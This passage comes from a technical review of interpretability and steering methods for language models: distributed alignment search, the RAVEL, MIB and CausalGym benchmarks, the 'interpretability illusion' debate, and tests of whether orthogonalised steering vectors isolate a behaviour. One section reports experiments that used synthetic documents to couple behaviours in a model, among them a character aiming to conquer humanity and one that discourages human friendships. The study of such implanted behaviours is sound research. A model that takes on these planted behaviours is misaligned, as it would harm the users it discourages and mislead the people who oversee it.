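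In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts from a random one, makes many swaps, and adjusts the rotation by gradient descent so that the predicted answers become more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed. Let x be the base activation, s the source activation, and W a matrix whose rows are the chosen axes, at right angles to one another and of length 1. Each swap is then

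x′ = x + WᵀW(s − x),

which leaves everything perpendicular to the axes unchanged.

A high success rate doesn't prove that the coordinates hold exactly the hypothesised value. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. They found coordinates that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", and every swap of them had the predicted effect on the training examples. But a further rotation split these coordinates almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model had stored the words themselves and their relation was only implicit.

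### RAVEL and its two scores

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods can change one attribute without changing the others. Their benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For cities, the attributes are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. In the main experiments, they swapped coordinates of Llama-2-7B's residual stream at the last token of the name.

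Suppose that the target is the country, the base is about Paris and the source is about Tokyo. After the swap, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that Paris is in Europe and that its people speak French. RAVEL measures the two halves of this separately:

- *Cause* is the percentage of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute.
- *Iso* (for isolation) is the percentage of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all the other attributes.

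Cause measures the effect on the target, and Iso measures the absence of cross-effects. The overall score is their mean. A swap that did nothing would have a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 100, so it would score about 50.

Plain DAS trains only for Cause, so it isn't penalised for using coordinates that also affect other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced a multi-task version, which also makes the swap in prompts about the other attributes and penalises the rotation when the model's answers change. This penalty, averaged over the other attributes, has the same weight as the original goal.

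The comparison also covered four other ways of choosing coordinates: principal components, a sparse autoencoder, an adversarial probe and a mask. The sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. The adversarial probe finds the subspace that a linear classifier needs to recognise the attribute, and the mask selects some of the activation's original coordinates. The table gives the overall scores, averaged over the five kinds of entity.

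| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation swapped | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS scored highest, but several other methods did no better than leaving the activation unchanged. The probe's poor result fits the earlier finding that a direction can work well for detection but poorly for control.

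### The price of isolation

The city results show what the second goal gains and costs. These scores are for cities that were absent from the training data:

| Target | DAS, Cause | DAS, Iso | Multi-task, Cause | Multi-task, Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
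| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
| Time zone | 74.0 | 71.0 | 62.4 | 92.9 |

With plain DAS, changing the country usually changed other attributes too. Adding the second goal raised the average Iso from 51.3 to 89.8 but lowered the average Cause from 73.0 to 57.1. In some cases, Iso was high mostly because the intervention changed very little. On new prompts about language, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.3 but a Cause of only 20.0. On new verbs, its average Cause was 8.8 and its overall score was 49.5.

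The average can also hide a single large cross-effect. For example, country would have an Iso of 82.7 if four of the other attributes survived 93% of swaps and language survived only 41%.

Huang and colleagues found that all five supervised methods had trouble separating country from language, and latitude from longitude, but that language and continent could be separated.

Logical implication doesn't explain the pattern, because a city's country nearly always determines its continent, yet the second goal largely stopped swaps of other attributes from changing the continent. Label correlation probably contributes to the difficulty with country and language, since the model has seen few cities in Japan where people mainly speak French. The second goal specifies the right answer for such a city but doesn't provide a natural activation for one. Country and language may also be causally linked.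 If later layers infer the language from the country, changing the country will change the language however well the rotation separates them at one layer.

Latitude and longitude are less strongly correlated, but their answers are the same kind of number, so the model may use some of the same directions to produce both.

The results depended on the layer, as they did for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Multi-task DAS could change a city's country fairly reliably from layer 8 onward, but its Iso score was about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 at layer 16.

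For people, the results varied by attribute. On new Nobel laureates, multi-task DAS had a Cause of 78.0 for gender and 58.0 for the field of the prize, but only 2.0 for birth year. A linear classifier showed the same contrast, with 93% accuracy for gender and 1% for birth year. The model may recall each birth year separately, which would leave no shared representation of birth year for a rotation to find.

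### Newer benchmarks and the comparison with difference vectors

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the city test on two newer models in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside models. Half of the questions were about the swapped attribute and half were about another one, so a swap with no effect would again score roughly 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes at each method's best layer.

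| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Mask on original coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Mask on principal components | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Mask on autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Whole activation swapped | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

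DAS was best in every column, though it led by only two points for country in Gemma. Across the benchmark's tasks, features from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the original coordinates.

Neither RAVEL nor MIB includes difference-in-means. One obstacle is that RAVEL's cities belong to 158 countries, while a difference vector contrasts only two groups. A fair comparison would need the whole subspace spanned by the countries' mean activations.

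In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) directly compared methods for finding a direction, using 29 grammar tasks with two possible answers. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators" calls for "are". In Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they took the activations for one sentence, the base, and replaced a single coordinate with its value from the other sentence, the source. Only the direction defining that coordinate differed between methods. They measured the effect as the logarithm of the factor by which this raised the odds of the source's word over the base's word.

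DAS can be powerful enough to make a model follow an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs. Arora and colleagues therefore also adjusted the scores for success on such a control task. The results for the largest model were:

| Direction | Effect | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Difference of means, corrected for covariance | 0.27 | 0.34 |
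| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An effect of 2.91 means the odds rose about 18-fold, and an effect of 9.95 means they rose about 21,000-fold. After the adjustment, however, the difference of means beat DAS in all three models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. Much of DAS's advantage in these models seems to come from its ability to force an output.

The covariance correction, which gives the best direction for detection under the assumptions described earlier, almost eliminated the effect. Noise may explain part of this failure, because each task had only 400 training examples for estimating the covariance.

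The adjusted score measures whether a direction is specific to the grammatical contrast, but it does not measure the direction's effects on other attributes. These benchmarks therefore do not show whether DAS isolates an attribute better than a difference vector does.

### Which pronoun to use for a person

Pronoun choice is closer to a behaviour than a city's country is. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied it with Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to swap. One of the paper's texts refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. The model would choose "they" if it kept track of the technician, "she" if it repeated the latest pronoun, and "he" if it followed the stereotype.

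The researchers trained a rotation for each of these three influences, then tested every rotation on data designed to isolate each influence. The rotation for repetition was clearly distinct. In all six models, it had the highest success rate of the three on the repetition data (0.68 to 0.99) and the lowest on the stereotype data (0.00 to 0.58).

The rotations for tracking and stereotypes overlapped. On the stereotype data in Qwen2.5-7B, the tracking rotation succeeded 94% of the time and the stereotype rotation 81%. Both influences link a pronoun to an occupation, which may be why they share coordinates. The data also limit what a rotation can learn, because two of the three influences always predict the same pronoun for the source text. With only three pronouns, Trinley and colleagues could not separate all three influences in a single dataset.

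### Can training find a pathway that the model doesn't use?

The main objection to DAS is that a swap may succeed by creating a signal that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies its input, x. Its three hidden units, h₁, h₂ and h₃, have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The output doesn't depend on h₁. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore reaches the output only through h₃.

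With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. But swapping along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The diagonal swap transfers the difference between the inputs from h₁, which the output ignores, to the dormant unit h₂.

A difference vector would avoid this problem. The difference between the two activations is (4, 0, 4), which has no component along h₂ because that unit never varies. Swapping along it produces (5, 0, 5), the network's normal activation for an input of 5. DAS can learn a direction with a component along h₂, because its training rewards any direction that produces the right output.

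Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence about Mary and John at a store that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model predicts "Mary", partly from the order of the names. Earlier research had found that the feed-forward block in layer 8 contributes little to this, but DAS found a direction among the block's internal units along which swapping activations removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the block's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. Swapping all the block's units slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name.

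In the residual stream, by contrast, the DAS direction shifted the preference by 141%, enough to reverse it on average, and the shift was still 128% in a comparable test. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend using DAS on the residual stream, with further checks on how the model uses the direction.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the test to h₃, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine in the small network. After they remove the part of h₃ that doesn't affect the output, swapping along the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5, so a genuine direction fails the test.

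This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 gives an output of 5 for both the genuine direction and the suspicious diagonal. Without rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and the diagonal keeps 40%, so the test can't identify the genuine direction in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions' roles. The case for an illusion thus rests on the real models.

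Wu and colleagues also note that the feed-forward direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that several parts of a model often contribute to one answer, so a large shift from a single part matters. The model preferred the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average. Removing 46.7% of that preference, measured in log odds, leaves about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change even though the model still usually chooses the same name.

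In some experiments, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues also argue that such a direction can overfit that pair. This criticism doesn't apply to the name experiment, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups largely agree about where DAS works. Wu and colleagues' rotation succeeded in 70% of swaps in GPT-2's residual stream and 4% of those in the feed-forward block. The city experiments also use the residual stream, so the objection is less serious for them. But a high Iso score can't rule out a dormant pathway, because such a pathway might change one answer without affecting the others.

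Training cannot always produce a rotation that works. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not control small networks with random weights, but it began to succeed when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. In *MIB*, DAS also failed to find a convincing "carry the one" signal in models adding two-digit numbers.

### Data and training for each approach

Computing a difference vector requires only texts with and without a behaviour, and one run of the model per text. DAS requires pairs of inputs and the correct answer after each swap. The multi-task version also requires the correct answers for everything that should stay the same. The training takes little computation. For Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues report about 50 seconds per 1,000 training swaps on one graphics processor, with 128 coordinates.

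Known answers are harder to obtain for behaviours. After a swap of countries, the right answer is a particular word, but a warmer or less sycophantic reply can take many forms. Researchers can restrict the model to a few options, as Trinley and colleagues did by comparing only the probabilities of the pronouns. A rotation trained on such short answers might not work in open conversation, though.

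The two-part training goal could still be used for a behaviour such as sycophancy. The training data could be factual questions with known answers, with coordinates swapped in from a run in which the model corrects a mistaken user. The swap should make the model give the right answer when the user in the base input is wrong, but leave it agreeing when the user is right. Including both cases would penalise a rotation that merely makes the model disagree. A difference vector computed only from cases with mistaken users includes no such penalty.

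## Coupled behaviours: why removing overlap can fail

Orthogonalising a vector against a confound's direction helps only if the confound comes from the vector's component along that direction. When behaviours are causally coupled, the target behaviour may itself cause the confound. Hahm and colleagues trained such couplings into models and tested whether orthogonalisation could undo them.

### A coupling that survives projection

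The researchers invented two other characters besides Ducky, the rubber duck that discourages human friendships. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees, and Quanquer is an alien who studies quantum mechanics to conquer humanity. For each character, a language model wrote 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels. The researchers mixed the documents with about the same amount of ordinary web text and trained Qwen3.5-9B to predict the next token on this mixture.

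The model showed neither of a character's behaviours until it had further training on one of them. After 1,000 examples of naming the owl as its favourite animal, for instance, it also began to name the acacia as its favourite tree. Across the three characters, the second behaviour reached rates of 49% to 93%. It stayed at or below 10% when the further training was on a similar behaviour that the documents didn't describe, such as a preference for cats.

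For the steering test, they computed a vector for each behaviour from the model that had read the documents. Five system prompts asked for the behaviour, and five asked for a contrasting behaviour or a refusal. Each set of prompts produced 500 replies, from 20 questions with five samples per question. They discarded replies that ignored the instruction, averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply, and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. They then added the target behaviour's vector at each of the 32 layers in turn, at a range of strengths, and collected ten replies per setting.

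Finally, they orthogonalised the target's vector against the untargeted behaviour's vector at every layer and repeated the test. The last two columns give the highest rate of the untargeted behaviour in any setting:

| Character | Target | Untargeted behaviour | Original vector | Orthogonalised vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacias | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum research | Aiming to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
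| Ducky | Rubber-duck style | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

Both versions of the vector produced the target behaviour in 100% of replies at their best setting. The changes in the last two columns are one reply out of ten, so orthogonalisation had no measurable effect on the peak. In a model that hadn't read the documents, steering towards the target never produced the untargeted behaviour at any layer or strength, so neither general disturbance of the model nor picking the best of many settings can explain the result.

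The maximum rates don't show whether some setting would have isolated the target behaviour. The untargeted behaviour appeared only in limited ranges of layers and strengths, and those ranges shifted after the projection. The rates for the two behaviours also come from different questions and may come from different settings.

Training the second behaviour away did work. Before training the model further on the target behaviour, Hahm and colleagues trained it to be less likely to give replies with the second behaviour. The second behaviour then stayed at 0%, while the target reached 98% to 100%. They tested this remedy with further training, not with steering, and it requires knowing the second behaviour in advance.

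The projection may have failed because later layers compute the confound from the target behaviour. Suppose an activation's first coordinate, t, measures the target, its second measures the confound, and a later layer adds max(0, t − 1) to the second. Adding (2, 0) to an activation of (0, 0) gives (2, 0), which contains no confound, but the later layer changes it to (2, 1).

Adding (2, −1) would cancel this effect, so the vector has to point more than 90° away from the confound. But this works at only one strength. At half strength the confound ends at −0.5, and at double strength it ends at 1. In this example, no single direction isolates the target at every strength.

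The model may also be able to produce the untargeted behaviour through several directions, in which case the projection removed only one of them.

### Hundreds of perpendicular vectors for one behaviour

In 2024, jacob g w, a participant in the MATS research training programme, found more than 800 mutually perpendicular vectors that made a small model, Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, write code. The model's activations have 2,048 dimensions. The search began with a vector that made the model write code when added at layer 8. Gradient descent then adjusted a new vector until it led to similar activations at layer 16. A projection after every step kept the new vector perpendicular to all those already found.

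Perhaps all these vectors contain a little of one true "code" direction. Because they are perpendicular, their squared cosines with any one direction add up to at most 1. With 800 vectors, the typical cosine is therefore at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had lengths of up to about 20, compared with 7 for the original, so their typical component along the shared direction could be at most about 0.7. If that were enough to produce code, a cosine of only 0.1 with the true direction would be enough for the original vector.

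An experiment with averages counts against this possibility. Averaging the vectors preserves their shared component and shrinks everything else, so if that component were enough, the average should still have produced code. But with the average of the first 20 vectors, the model still gave its usual refusal to the test prompt. Averages did produce code after jacob g w scaled them back up. Total length therefore seems to matter, not just the amount of one shared direction.

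A commenter found that different code vectors produced activations with high cosine similarity at layer 16. Random vectors added at layer 8 produced much less similar activations. The layers in between thus turn perpendicular code vectors into similar activations. Training had selected the vectors for this property, so the comparison helps explain how they work but doesn't show how common such vectors are.

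The experiment shows that vectors at right angles at one layer can still produce the same behaviour. It is weaker evidence about difference vectors, because these duplicates were found through training, and those that jacob g w shortened to the original's length no longer produced code. Kelkar and colleagues found a milder case without such a search. Their role vectors reduced sycophancy despite being nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector. If a confound has even a few such directions, the others can still produce it after one is projected out.

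### One vector that steers four tasks

Vector rotation also relies on a direction keeping its meaning when it is scaled or added to another vector. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives a counterexample to each assumption.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and found four strengths, α₁ to α₄, at which it steers a model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. Adding α₁v produces only the first task, adding α₂v produces only the second, and so on. In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but adding them together steers towards an unrelated third task.

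The first result shows that a vector's effect at one strength may not predict its effect at another. A vector could pass a test for cross-effects at strength 1 and produce an entirely different behaviour at strength 2. The second result shows that two vectors may have different effects when combined than when tested separately, which matters for setting several traits at once.

Both results concern vectors trained for the purpose by gradient descent. Difference vectors may behave more simply, as they did when Feng and colleagues combined personality vectors. Hewitt anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are also odd objects, that trained vectors steer better, and that critics whose case depends on the word "natural" should define it.

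This is a fair challenge to the critics, but it isn't evidence that difference vectors change meaning with strength. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. An experimenter can check whether a particular difference vector is linear by testing it at several strengths.

### When the overlap does the work

Removing overlap can also weaken the target behaviour if the shared component made the vector effective. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports such a component in vectors for mentioning a topic such as coffee, writing in a particular style, refusing requests and talking nonsense.

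Activations from just before the model produces a behaviour generally gave better steering vectors than activations from text that already contains it. The average success rate across three models was 0.476 using activations from the last token of a prompt that asks for the behaviour, and 0.198 using activations averaged over the tokens of an answer that shows it. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and was still readable.

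Vectors averaged over both the prompt and the answer worked better than vectors averaged over the answer alone. Ye and colleagues suspected that the prompt-and-answer vectors contain a component that represents being about to produce the behaviour. To test this, they subtracted activations for contrasting prompts from activations just before the behaviour, and took the direction along which the differences varied most. They then projected this direction out of the prompt-and-answer vectors, using the same formula that other researchers use to remove a confound.

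Steering success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each model lost 35% to 41% of its original success rate. The remaining vectors still worked to some extent, so the removed component accounts for only part of the effect.

The same thing could happen when researchers orthogonalise a target against a confound. If both vectors contain a component for preparing a certain kind of reply, the projection removes it from the target's vector, and both behaviours become less common. Someone who measured only the confound would wrongly conclude that the vector had become more specific to the target, when it had become weaker.

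Ye and colleagues obtained better vectors by changing the subtraction. Their prompts contained an instruction, some examples, and a final question with the beginning of an answer. They subtracted the activation for the final question and partial answer alone from the activation for each full prompt. This removes the features of that particular question and leaves mostly the effect of the instruction and examples. In Gemma, vectors averaged from these differences succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 60% for an ordinary subtraction of contrasting prompts. The figures were 55% and 35% in Llama, and 73% and 58% in Qwen.

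### Perfect detection without control

A difference vector may have little useful effect even before rotation. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* studied questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, in Gemma-2-2B. The difference between the mean activations for invented and real things separated the two groups perfectly, but adding this vector made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

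The two groups of prompts probably differed in other ways too. The tokens that the vector promoted most had no clear common meaning, and the researchers suggest that the vector captured differences in prompt structure. Another reason is that the model's output depended mainly on something else. For the Norlandia question, the model's next-token prediction in a late layer was "Nor", the start of the name, with a probability of about 99%. Removing the component along a detection direction barely changed this.

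The difference vector had a cosine of −0.06 with a refusal direction built from the model's output weights. This refusal direction favours words such as "No" and "cannot" over words such as "The" and "Yes". A second detection direction, built from the output weights for words such as "Unfortunately" and "There", had a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction. This second cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models, and almost the same in Gemma before and after instruction training.

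The researchers treat this consistent value as a sign of how models separate detection from action. But the word lists overlap. "I" is on the favoured side of both and "The" is on the other side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If the words' weight vectors were perpendicular and equally long, these shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The small positive cosine may therefore be due more to the choice of words than to how the models work.

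*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* also tested turning the second detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal. On a separate set of test questions, the model refused 73% of questions about obviously invented things, up from 40% without steering, and 60% of questions about subtler inventions, up from 13%. It wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

These figures compare the rotated direction with no steering, so they don't show what the rotation added. In an earlier trial with 20 invented things, the refusal rate was 60% without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction, and 90% with the direction rotated by 15 degrees. The rotation added only one refusal, so most of the benefit in that trial came from the unrotated direction.

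A second behaviour shows that a low cosine between a difference vector and a steering direction can occur whether a behaviour is easy or hard to steer, so the cosine is also a poor guide to which vectors will work. Gemma normally wraps data in formatting marks. A direction from the output weights both detected the marks and removed them in every test, even though it was nearly perpendicular to the difference vector for the same behaviour.

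### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

The results so far concern average behaviour, but a vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. They keep the assumption that each concept has a direction, but drop the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A model can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap.

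For a single prompt, Gao and colleagues define the *axis* as the line along the difference between the activation that leads to the usual reply and one that leads to a fluent reply with the target concept. This difference is a sum of contributions from several concepts. Each contribution may point away from the axis, but the parts perpendicular to the axis cancel because the sum lies on it.

A steering vector is computed from many prompts, so it usually deviates from the axis of any single prompt. Gao and colleagues describe this deviation in a plane perpendicular to the axis. One direction in the plane comes from the target concept's perpendicular component, and the other comes from the main perpendicular variation of the other concepts. In some sectors of the plane, the deviation adds more of the target than of the other concepts, so the target appears at a lower steering strength. In other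 sectors, the other concepts dominate and delay or suppress the target. The hypothesis is named after the axis and the sectors around it.

According to the hypothesis, the size of the deviation is predictable but the helpful sectors are not. With more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures can add up to the same difference vector. For example, if we add a third direction c = (0, 1) to the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) from the worked example, the difference (1.6, 0.8) could be either a + b or 1.6a + 0.8c. Projecting out b changes the vector in the same way in both cases, although only the first mixture contains the confound b.

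Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 100 concepts in Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. When they reduced the steering vector's deviation from each prompt's axis, the model needed stronger steering before it expressed the concept, but its text stayed coherent for longer. They also found that prompts with similar difference vectors had essentially no tendency to respond at similar strengths (correlation −0.034).

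Both results are consistent with the hypothesis, but the second supports it only weakly, because noise in measuring when a concept first appears could also hide a relationship. The clearest maps of the sectors come from vectors the researchers optimised for individual prompts, so they raise the same doubt as Hewitt's vectors.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives a simpler account, that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction. In its experiments, steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of training activations pointed in similar directions. Both accounts can be right, since a coherent direction may predict which behaviours can be steered overall, while the position relative to each prompt's axis affects which prompts respond.

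The cylindrical hypothesis barely addresses causal coupling, since it includes no mechanism by which one concept causes another. But it suggests that an orthogonalised vector may isolate a target on average while leaving the confound in some replies and suppressing it in others.

### Splitting a vector with a sparse autoencoder

Another approach is to try to split the difference vector into its parts, as Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do with a small sparse autoencoder in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, instead of choosing a confound and rotating away from it.

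For a medical vector, they collected activations from answers to medical questions and from answers to general instructions. They paired each token's activation in the first group with the most similar one in the second and took the difference. This gives many individual differences instead of a single average. They then trained the autoencoder to rebuild each difference by adding positive amounts of vectors from a set of 16, using four on average.

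To find out what each of the 16 vectors does, they steered with it and asked a language model to describe how the replies changed. Automatic checks then removed vectors that were irrelevant, redundant or poorly described. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20, the four remaining vectors produced replies about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The original difference vector had produced a mixture of all these topics.

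Hiramatsu and colleagues measured consistency by asking a language model to name the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 replies. They turned these names into vectors and averaged the cosine similarities between them. For the medical data, scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.21 for the difference vectors and from 0.33 to 0.46 for the separate parts. A second dataset, which contrasted unsafe with safe replies, gave similar results in three of four settings. In the fourth, the difference vector already produced mostly one topic and scored 0.50, above the parts' average of 0.44.

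The automatic selection accounts for some of this gain. When the researchers applied it to randomly chosen individual differences, the ones it kept were also more consistent than the average vector, though usually less so than the autoencoder's parts. With the same selection, the perpendicular axes from singular value decomposition did about as well as the autoencoder and scored higher in five of eight settings, so a suitable rotation of the coordinates can also separate topics. Only the autoencoder found more specific parts when it had more than 16 vectors to work with.

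Hiramatsu and colleagues also projected one of the separated, unwanted parts out of the safety-related vector. This clearly changed the model's behaviour at Qwen's middle layer, but had much less effect at the later layers of either model.

Splitting takes more data and work than computing a mean difference. The split used 8,192 prompts and replies from each group, while a typical CAA vector uses a few hundred pairs. It also relied on language models to describe, score and select the parts, and no human checked those descriptions against a known answer. The result depends on the training data, the number of vectors and the network's random starting point, and it doesn't cover every concept in the data.

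The names of the parts also need caution. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. The matching concept's feature ranked in the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. A vector can therefore produce a concept in the text without containing the feature that researchers associate with that concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by naming each part after its effect on the replies.

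### Controls for a claim of isolation

Isolation has to be tested on the steered model's replies, because it isn't guaranteed by directions being at right angles or by a direction detecting its behaviour well. An experimenter should measure how much steering one behaviour changes the others from their unsteered levels, using behaviours that have room to rise and fall, and steering both positively and negatively.

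The list of behaviours should include some that seem unrelated to the target. In another of Hahm and colleagues' experiments, one set of documents linked Ducky's style to discouraging friendships, and a second set linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky. After training on Ducky's style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its replies to questions about presents, although no document had linked the style to whisky. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* also recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity on good text, because steering often reduces general performance.

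It takes many replies to support a claim that a cross-effect is absent. If a behaviour appears in none of ten replies, its true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 replies, all without the behaviour.

The comparison also has to hold the target effect constant. Suppose the original vector produces the target in 80% of replies and the confound in 40%, while the orthogonalised vector produces them in 40% and 20%. The confound has halved, but weaker steering with the original vector might have done the same. A fair comparison of the confound uses steering strengths at which both vectors produce the target equally often. If the orthogonalised vector can't match the original's target effect at any usable strength, the projection may have removed the component that produced the target behaviour.

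Testing several strengths also guards against the effect Hewitt demonstrated, and against couplings that start only above a threshold. The range should cover every strength the developer plans to use. If the model will run with several vectors at once, the same tests should cover the combination.

Random directions show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* compared its formatting direction with 100 random directions of the same length, and none of them removed the formatting marks. But completely random directions may be too easy a comparison. Another commenter on jacob g w's post reported that, in GPT-2, random directions with the same covariance as real activations had much stronger effects than completely random ones.

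Orthogonalisation needs a random control of its own. Let v̂ be the target's vector scaled to length 1, φ its angle with the confound, and w a random unit vector perpendicular to v̂. The direction

cos φ · v̂ + sin φ · w

has the same cosine with the target as the confound does. Projecting it out turns the target's vector by the same angle and shortens it by the same factor, but without aiming at the confound. If the confound falls just as much after this random turn, its own direction isn't the reason for the improvement.
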